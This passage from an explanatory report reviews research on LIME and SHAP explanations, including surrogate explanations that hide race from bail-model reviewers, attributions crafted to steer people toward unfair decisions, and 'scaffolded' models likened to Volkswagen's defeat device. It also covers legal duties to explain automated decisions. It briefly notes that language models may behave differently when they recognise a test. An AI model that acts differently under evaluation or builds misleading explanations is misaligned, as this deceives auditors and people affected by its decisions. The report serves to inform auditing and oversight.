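Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies who regularly used methods such as LIME and SHAP. Almost always, 22 of them ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. They usually looked at the top five to ten features. Most considered two explanations to disagree if they had different top features, ordered them differently or gave the same feature opposite signs. Only one thought the attributions themselves were comparable across methods.

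Krishna and colleagues then compared LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods. For a neural network trained on seven COMPAS features, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for several defendants. Random error can't explain much of this, because Kernel SHAP covered all 128 subsets of the features and LIME used 3,000 samples. The methods seemed to agree better on which features were in the top five, but this is a lenient test because two lists of five features picked at random from seven share 71% of their features on average.

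Disagreement was worse on text. The news sentences averaged about 44 words, and for most pairs of methods, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. Some of this disagreement may be random error, because LIME and Kernel SHAP used only 500 perturbed inputs per sentence. The researchers chose that number because the attributions barely changed beyond it, but the rankings may still have been unstable, as in Yang and colleagues' repeated runs. On images divided into regions, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

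To find out how people choose, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations of COMPAS predictions to 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies. Each person saw five pairs. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and a gradient-based method called Gradient × Input 7% of the time. They gave three main reasons:

- One method was better in general, for example because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
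- One explanation matched their intuition better (32%).
- LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

The experiment shows how people choose between explanations, but not whether they choose well, because nobody knew the correct explanation. Relying on intuition is still risky for an auditor, since someone who always preferred the more plausible of two lists would have rejected LIME's useful one in the newsgroup example.

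The paper's best-known figure is that 86% of practitioners resolved disagreements between explanations with arbitrary rules of thumb or didn't know how to resolve them. The 86% is 12 of the 14 participants who said they met such disagreements at work, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 96%. The other two suggested measuring how faithful each explanation was.

*Why do explanations fail?* (2024), a review, cites user studies in which conflicting explanations confused people and lowered their trust in the system. People who see a conflict at least have a warning that something may be wrong, which they wouldn't have if they saw only one explanation.

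### Trust in a discriminatory bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested whether a misleading explanation could make people trust a model they would otherwise reject. They first asked 47 law students which features a bail model should use. The students objected most to race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail terms and missed court dates. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but ignored jail terms and missed court dates. The model consisted of if-then rules, so they could also show people the model itself.

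The researchers wrote a program that generated three explanations, also made of rules, that agreed with the model on 97% to 99% of cases. In the main experiment, 41 of the students saw either the model or one of the explanations and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Would deploy the model |
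|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani report that the third explanation made students 9.8 times as likely to trust the model. With only about ten students per group, the 9.1% is probably one student out of 11, and a second student trusting the model would have halved the ratio. The effect is harder to dismiss, since chance alone would produce a gap this large in only about one in a thousand experiments.

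The experiment measured stated trust, and the students had no means of discovering the truth. They saw an accurate-looking summary without race in it and reasonably concluded that the model ignored race. They were in much the same position as a rejected applicant who has only the company's explanation. The other six students could explore several explanations, including ones that showed how the model treated different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people can't prove much, but the result fits the case for letting auditors ask their own questions. (None of these explanations came from LIME or SHAP.)

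### Explanations designed to sway decisions

Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, measured what people did as well as what they thought. US-based online workers each judged 15 cases with the help of an AI recommendation and a list of attributions. The four tasks were predicting income, predicting reoffending, spotting bias in short texts, and spotting toxic content in short texts.

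Li and Yin recorded how 272 people responded to various explanations and trained a small neural network to predict their decisions. They then searched for attributions that would push people towards unfair decisions, such as predicting that black defendants would reoffend and white defendants would not. The search started from random numbers and never queried the AI. Apart from pushing people towards unfair decisions, the attributions only had to add up in the direction of the AI's recommendation, so they contained no real information about how the AI had reached it.

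In the main experiment, 913 people saw either the manipulated attributions or those from LIME or SHAP. The AI's recommendations were the same for everyone. The manipulation significantly widened the gap between groups in false positives for income and reoffending, and in false negatives for biased text. For toxic text, the effect was weaker and only marginally significant. Yet people rated the manipulated explanations just as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the real ones.

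Li and Yin conclude that people generally did not notice anything abnormal. However, each participant saw only one kind of explanation and nobody asked them to look for manipulation, so an auditor who compared several kinds might do better.

A second experiment used the same technique to steer people towards the decision most likely to be correct. On three of the four tasks, people were significantly more accurate with it than with LIME and SHAP. An explanation can therefore help people make better decisions without describing the model faithfully, so a user study that measures only accuracy can't show that an explanation is true.

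### Data scientists and planted errors

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested whether explanation tools help data scientists find problems. They gave 11 employees of a large technology company a model trained on an altered version of the Adult Income data. Five used SHAP, and the other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which adds up one curve per feature and can be read directly from a chart.

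The exercise contained six problems. For example, Kaur and colleagues had changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, but found only 2.5 problems on average. This average overstates how well they spotted problems in the data, because most of the successes came from two general questions, such as whether a model trained on 1994 data would still work. The four problems in the data itself produced 11 successes out of a possible 44, and only four people questioned the jump at 38. Participants still rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

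Some participants trusted the tools because they were popular. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". The exercise had no group without a tool, so it doesn't show whether the tools helped or hindered.

A survey of 197 data scientists then tested whether they would notice a nonsensical explanation. About half saw normal charts from SHAP or the GAM. The rest saw charts with rearranged feature names, so that the least important features appeared most important.

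The scrambled charts lowered people's confidence that the model was reasonable, but had no significant effect on their confidence in the explanations or their willingness to deploy the model. Few people in any group voiced suspicions, and the scrambled charts did not significantly change how many did. About two thirds of all participants rated the model as more ready than not for deployment. GAM users answered more questions about their charts correctly than SHAP users did, but the questions tested only whether people could read the charts, not whether they could tell that the charts were wrong.

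People therefore seem to notice some bad explanations without acting on what they notice. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports a similar result from an experiment with 327 participants. Explanations that matched the system poorly lowered trust if the system was moderately accurate, but what people reported differed from how they acted. Scaffolded models are a harder test because their builders can choose a decoy that looks sensible.

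### Professional users

The most relevant evidence on professionals comes from *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, a study mostly by researchers at the fraud-detection company Feedzai. It involved 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts, and 3,735 reviews of cases covering fraud, credit, income and maternal health. Participants saw one of eight versions of Shapley values or no explanation, on an otherwise identical screen. The paper reports that no version improved performance, while explanations consistently raised confidence, the same pattern mentioned earlier for conditional Shapley values. The comparison with no explanation makes this stronger evidence than Kaur and colleagues' exercise. The result also suggests that the problem isn't limited to deliberate manipulation, since nobody had manipulated these attributions.

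*The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment with counsellors at a public employment service. A model predicted which jobseekers were at risk of long-term unemployment, and one group of counsellors also saw SHAP explanations. This group made worse decisions when the explanation displayed a feature that conflicted with their existing beliefs. Wan and colleagues argue that such a feature draws attention away from other relevant information.

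Agreeing too readily with the model is a particular danger for an auditor. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's decisions, even wrong ones. *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Goyal, Nguyen and Baumler, 2023) found that explanations helped people notice direct bias but not bias through proxies. With both kinds, explanations tended to make people agree more with the model's biased decisions. Telling people about the bias, or about the proxy's link to the protected attribute, reduced this effect for proxies. So an auditor who sees that SHAP ranks postcode high also needs to know how postcode relates to race.

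### Favourite explanations of text

Two studies of text classifiers directly tested whether explanations help people understand a classifier by asking them to predict its answers. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, participants made these predictions before and after seeing explanations. Those who saw LIME's explanations did 13% worse afterwards, a statistically significant drop, while the gains with SHAP and Anchor were not significant. Yet participants rated LIME the most useful of the three.

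*Exploring the Plausibility of Hate and Counter Speech Detectors with Explainable AI* (2024) similarly found that participants preferred LIME to Integrated Gradients on nearly every criterion. Yet Integrated Gradients helped them most with the predictions, even though it gave them the least confidence. A company that chooses an explanation method by user preference could easily choose one that helps users less.

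### Does it help to show the uncertainty?

Error bars might help keep people from trusting explanations too much. *Show or Suppress?* (2021) tested them on 131 online workers, who used a predicted quality score to decide whether to accept or reject wines. Some workers saw only attributions for properties such as alcohol content, while others saw each attribution with a margin of error, such as −6.1 ± 1.9.

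The margins made people slower, at 18.3 seconds per wine instead of 15.3, but not more accurate. They got about 12.0 of 15 decisions right, compared with 12.6 with ordinary attributions. Neither that difference nor the changes in trust and confidence were significant. In earlier interviews, one participant used a margin to justify an existing belief. She thought a feature should count in the wine's favour, and the range around its slightly negative attribution let her treat it as positive.

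A third version reduced the attributions of uncertain features instead of showing the margins, and people got about 13.9 of 15 decisions right. But the researchers had selected only wines for which the system's score led to the correct decision, so anyone who followed it every time would have got all 15 right. The experiment therefore could not show whether seeing the margins helps people catch the system's mistakes. The uncertainty came from imprecise chemical measurements, not from the random sampling in LIME or SHAP.

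More recent studies tested other kinds of uncertainty. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), showing the uncertainty of a forecast lowered people's confidence, but confidence was not significantly related to performance. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) studied counterfactual explanations. People relied on the AI more when explanations gave a range of values than when they had no explanation, but explanations with single values had no significant effect. The benefit of ranges disappeared when the researchers hid important features.

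None of these experiments showed people the results of several runs of LIME or SHAP, so they did not test whether people make better decisions when told "race was in the top three in 6 runs out of 10" than when shown the list from one run.

### How an audit differs from these experiments

None of these studies took place during a real audit. Law students have no responsibility for the bail model they approve, and an online worker who can earn a $1 bonus has little reason to investigate a strange attribution. An auditor has more time, can usually query the model and is looking for faults, so should be harder to deceive. But the fraud analysts and employment counsellors were doing familiar work, and explanations didn't reliably help them.

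It's also unclear how much people would benefit from better explanations. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) says that the evidence that explanations help users is mixed, and that the link between an explanation's measured correctness and people's understanding is largely untested. Reducing the random error in an explanation might therefore not change an auditor's conclusions.

A direct test would give auditors a set of models, some of them secretly discriminatory, and ask which ones should fail. One group could see a single LIME explanation per case, and the other could see ten, each run with a different seed. If the extra runs raised the share of correct verdicts from 50% to 70%, and each auditor judged one model, the experiment would need about 93 auditors per group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With ten per group, as in Lakkaraju and Bastani's experiment,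 the chance would be only about 15%.

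## Deployed systems and what the law asks for

Researchers built nearly all the deceptive models described so far for their own experiments. Much less evidence comes from systems in public use. One of the few detailed studies of a company's explanations examined how Facebook explained its advertisements. Facebook did not use LIME or SHAP for these explanations.

### Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button

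Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button gave users a reason for each advertisement. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues (2018) tested these reasons in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*. They wrote a browser extension that collected 26,173 advertisements and their explanations from 35 users, then bought advertisements aimed at the same users. Because they had chosen the targeting criteria for the advertisements they bought, they could check Facebook's explanations against those criteria, which a rejected loan applicant can almost never do.

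The explanation named at most one attribute, however many the researchers used for targeting. Facebook appeared to choose it by a fixed rule that favoured the most common one. Andreou and colleagues warn that a malicious advertiser could exploit this. For example, an advertiser who wants to reach only people with a particular illness could add a second condition that nearly everyone meets, such as using a mobile phone. The explanation might then mention only the phone, which would be true but would leave out the illness, the condition that determined who saw the advertisement.

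Some explanations also suggested that the advertiser might have chosen attributes that it had never specified. Quartz gives the example of location.

A separate page listed what Facebook had inferred about each user, but it omitted data bought from brokers. In the United States, outside sources supplied 507 of the 1,121 attributes that advertisers could choose from.

According to Quartz, Facebook replied that it reviews every advertisement before publication to try to catch malicious advertisers. This review might stop some abuse, but it would not make the explanations complete.

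The study shows that advertisers could have hidden discrimination this way, but not that any did. It also provides no evidence about random error, because Facebook's rule gave the same answer every time. Meta has since handed more of the targeting to AI, so an advertiser's own choices now have less influence on who sees an advertisement.

### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a proven case of a product that behaved differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cars' software used signals such as steering-wheel position, speed and air pressure to recognise an official emissions test. The software ran the full emissions controls only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty to criminal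 charges in the United States.

A scaffolded model detects a test in a similar way, using perturbed inputs instead of the steering wheel. Volkswagen was caught after researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in the cars and drove them on ordinary roads. An outcome test on real records similarly checks how a credit model behaves in ordinary use.

The comparison with Volkswagen has limits. Carmakers had to pass the emissions test to sell their cars, and the test followed a published procedure. No law discussed below requires a model to pass a LIME or SHAP test, so a company has less reason to build a detector. The emissions test also measured what regulators cared about, whereas an explanation only describes a decision. The Volkswagen case therefore shows that a large company may cheat on a test when the incentives are strong enough, but not how often AI companies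 do so.

### No confirmed case so far

As of late 2026, no one appears to have publicly confirmed that a deployed model was built to deceive LIME or SHAP. The closest documented case is probably Meta's removal of the scam advertisements that Japanese regulators would have found in their searches, but it did not involve an explanation method.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried, because a successful scaffolded model would give an auditor an innocent-looking explanation, and few outsiders can query commercial models. But a company that wants to hide discrimination has easier options, such as choosing a favourable explanation or refusing to give one. The laboratory results are therefore better read as a warning about what an explanation can prove than as an estimate of how common fraud is.

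Researchers have also reported that language models can behave differently when they appear to recognise a test, but these reports are about the models' answers, not their LIME or SHAP explanations.

### Four legal duties

Three of the laws below require reasons or explanations, and the fourth requires a comparison of outcomes. None of them names LIME or SHAP.

| Law | Who produces the explanation or audit | Access for outsiders | Required method |
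|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the AI system | None for the person affected; authorities can obtain documents | None |
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | A court or data protection authority can see disputed trade secrets | None |
| US Regulation B (credit) | The lender | None for the applicant; supervisors can examine the lender | None, but the official commentary gives two examples |
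| New York City Local Law 144 (hiring) | An independent auditor | Data on candidates and results | Ratios of selection rates or scores |

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

*Article 86*, as published by the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of certain decisions based on the output of high-risk AI systems. It covers most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, including those used in employment, education and access to essential services. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

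The deployer (the organisation using the system) must explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". A bank that licenses its credit model from another company would have to explain decisions made with a model it may only partly understand.

The date from which Article 86 applies is hard to determine. The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union in July, kept that date but postponed three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it already applies.

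However, the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk. A deployer could argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until that rule applies. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, which is not postponed. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, says the legal framework for high-risk systems in general is postponed to 2027 or 2028, but does not settle this point.

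A second difficulty is that the amended Article 111, read literally, could exclude most systems in use in late 2026 from Article 86, even if Article 86 itself applies. Under Article 111, the Act applies to operators, including deployers, of high-risk systems put into service before the new date only if the systems' design changes significantly from then on. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. There appears to be no official interpretation of how these provisions fit together.

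The European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) calls for guidelines on Article 86 in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). It wants explanations detailed enough for people to recognise discrimination or a breach of the Act. They could then complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. BEUC also wants companies to provide explanations without waiting for a request.

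This plan works best against an honest company. If a hiring tool penalised a career break, an honest explanation might reveal it and the candidate could complain, but a dishonest company could give a harmless reason and leave the candidate with no grounds for suspicion. Le Merrer and Trédan note that associations traditionally test nightclubs for discrimination by sending several people who differ only in the characteristic at issue. Article 86 does not give anyone the right to run such a test on a hiring tool.

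If a deployer uses LIME to explain why a language model rejected a job application, random error might change which words count as the "main elements" from one run to the next. The deployer could rerun LIME until the list looked harmless, and the article does not require the deployer to disclose the seed, the sampling budget or the removal method.

### What authorities can obtain under the AI Act

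Authorities have more power than the people affected. Under the amended Article 77, an authority such as a national equality body can ask the market surveillance authority for information and documents it needs to do its job. The market surveillance authority must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. If the documents are not enough to establish whether fundamental rights have been breached, the equality body can ask the market surveillance authority to organise technical tests of the system.

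The European Commission's AI Office has stronger powers over the systems it supervises, including some built on general-purpose AI models. It can inspect companies' premises, appoint independent auditors, and order companies to provide access to their systems and explain them. A company that gives it misleading information can be fined, which addresses deliberate deception better than a technical defence against scaffolding does, but only if somebody discovers the deception. But national authorities would probably supervise most credit models, and several countries had not yet appointed theirs when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026.

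The July amendments may also make outcome tests easier. Comparing decisions by race requires data on people's race, and EU law restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a lets more companies process it where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the article does not oblige anyone to look for bias in systems outside the high-risk category.

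### The GDPR and a €10 phone contract

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act also provides a right to an explanation, but only where no other EU law does. The GDPR's rule covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so Article 86 can apply when a person also takes part.

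In the leading case, an Austrian phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, even though her credit score was good (*Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR*, 2025). An Austrian court found that the agency had not given her meaningful information about the logic involved, and a second court asked what the agency had to do to put this right.

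The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough. The central passage, quoted by the German data protection blog datenschutz notizen, requires the explanation to be "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible".

A company that fairwashes by explaining a fairer surrogate instead of its real model would not meet the "actually applied" standard, even if the two models agreed on 98% of customers. The customer would still need some way to detect the substitution.

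The Court also suggested that a company could tell people how much a change in their data would have changed the result. SHAP is poorly suited to this, because its attributions do not reliably predict what happens when one feature changes. A credit agency can find this out more directly by changing the customer's data and rerunning its model.

If a company believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to an authority or court, which weighs the competing interests, as MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports. The authority or court may therefore see more than the customer. But if it receives only a list of SHAP values, it can't check them any better than the customer could. To check them, it would need the background data and the ability to query the model.

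The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rule on automated decisions in November 2025. A draft compromise among the member states appears to have dropped them, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. Negotiations on the wider package were still under way in July 2026 (EDRi, *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026).

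### British guidance on LIME and SHAP

The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces the British version of the GDPR, and the Alan Turing Institute discuss LIME and SHAP by name in their guidance *Explaining decisions made with AI* (2020). They describe both methods as possible supplements to a complex model.

The guidance warns that there is no settled definition of the neighbourhood that LIME explains, and that small changes to its size can produce very different explanations. For SHAP, it warns that approximate calculations reduce accuracy and that the usual sampling treats features as independent. The guidance addresses organisations that want to explain their own decisions honestly. It does not set a minimum number of runs or a test that an explanation must pass.

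### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a US lender that refuses credit must either give the applicant the specific principal reasons or tell them they can ask for those reasons. The lender writes the reasons, and the applicant gets no access to the model.

The regulation's official commentary says that the reasons must describe the factors the lender actually considered, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help. It gives two acceptable ways to select the reasons for a credit-scoring system, but does not require any particular method. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants, then give the factors with the largest shortfalls as the reasons.

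These two comparisons can produce different answers. In this invented example, the applicant has 45 points in total and needs 65 to pass.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Average, all applicants | Shortfall against just passed | Shortfall against all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 35 | 30 | 15 | 10 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 20 | 32 | 5 | 17 |
| Payment history | 10 | 12 | 15 | 2 | 5 |

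Income is the main reason in the first comparison and debt in the second. For a scorecard that adds up points, each shortfall is the factor's exact Shapley value with the sign reversed, and the comparison group is the background data. The commentary therefore allows a lender to use either of two choices of background data. It also allows other methods that give substantially similar results, which might include SHAP.

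With a more complicated model and dozens of factors, random error also becomes a problem. If the fourth and fifth factors are nearly tied, the random seed may determine which one appears as the fourth reason in the letter.

In a 2022 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for the regulation, warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model. It said that lenders must be able to validate the approximation, and that this may not be possible for less interpretable models. Lenders therefore have to show that their reasons are accurate, but the circular gives no method for doing this. A high R² on perturbed inputs would be weak evidence.

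If a lender used a scaffolded model, the letter might name a decoy in place of a protected attribute. That would break the rule, because the decoy was not the reason for the decision.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

Local Law 144, which New York City has enforced since July 2023, prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. These audits do not use explanations of the tools' decisions. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

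The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest rate among the groups. Groups are compared by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. A low ratio must be published, but it does not automatically ban the tool, because the law sets no minimum.

Neither LIME's random error nor the choice of SHAP's background data can affect such a ratio. Detecting perturbed inputs would not help a company deceive the auditor either, because the audit normally uses past results from real candidates. The result still depends on the choice of data and measure.

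The city's rules allow auditors to combine data from several employers that use the same tool, which can hide disparities at individual employers. Suppose two employers each assess 500 men and 500 women. The first selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women, and the second does the reverse. Together they select 30% of each group, so the published ratio is 1, even though the first employer selected women at half the rate of men.

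For tools that give scores, the rules require a comparison of the share of each group that scores above the median. This can hide larger gaps near the top. Suppose women's scores average a fifth of a standard deviation below men's and both follow a normal distribution. Women's share divided by men's is then about 0.85 at the median. With equal numbers of men and women, that ratio falls to about 0.66 for the top 5% of scorers. An employer that interviews only the highest scorers would therefore discriminate more than the published figure suggests.

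The annual schedule also leaves time for a company to change its model after the audit, a risk that Verma and colleagues quantify. An audit of outcomes can miss unequal treatment. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who differ only in their protected group and are both approved, although the model penalises one more heavily for debt and gives the other more credit for income. An explanation might reveal this difference, but only if the auditor had good reason to trust the explanation.
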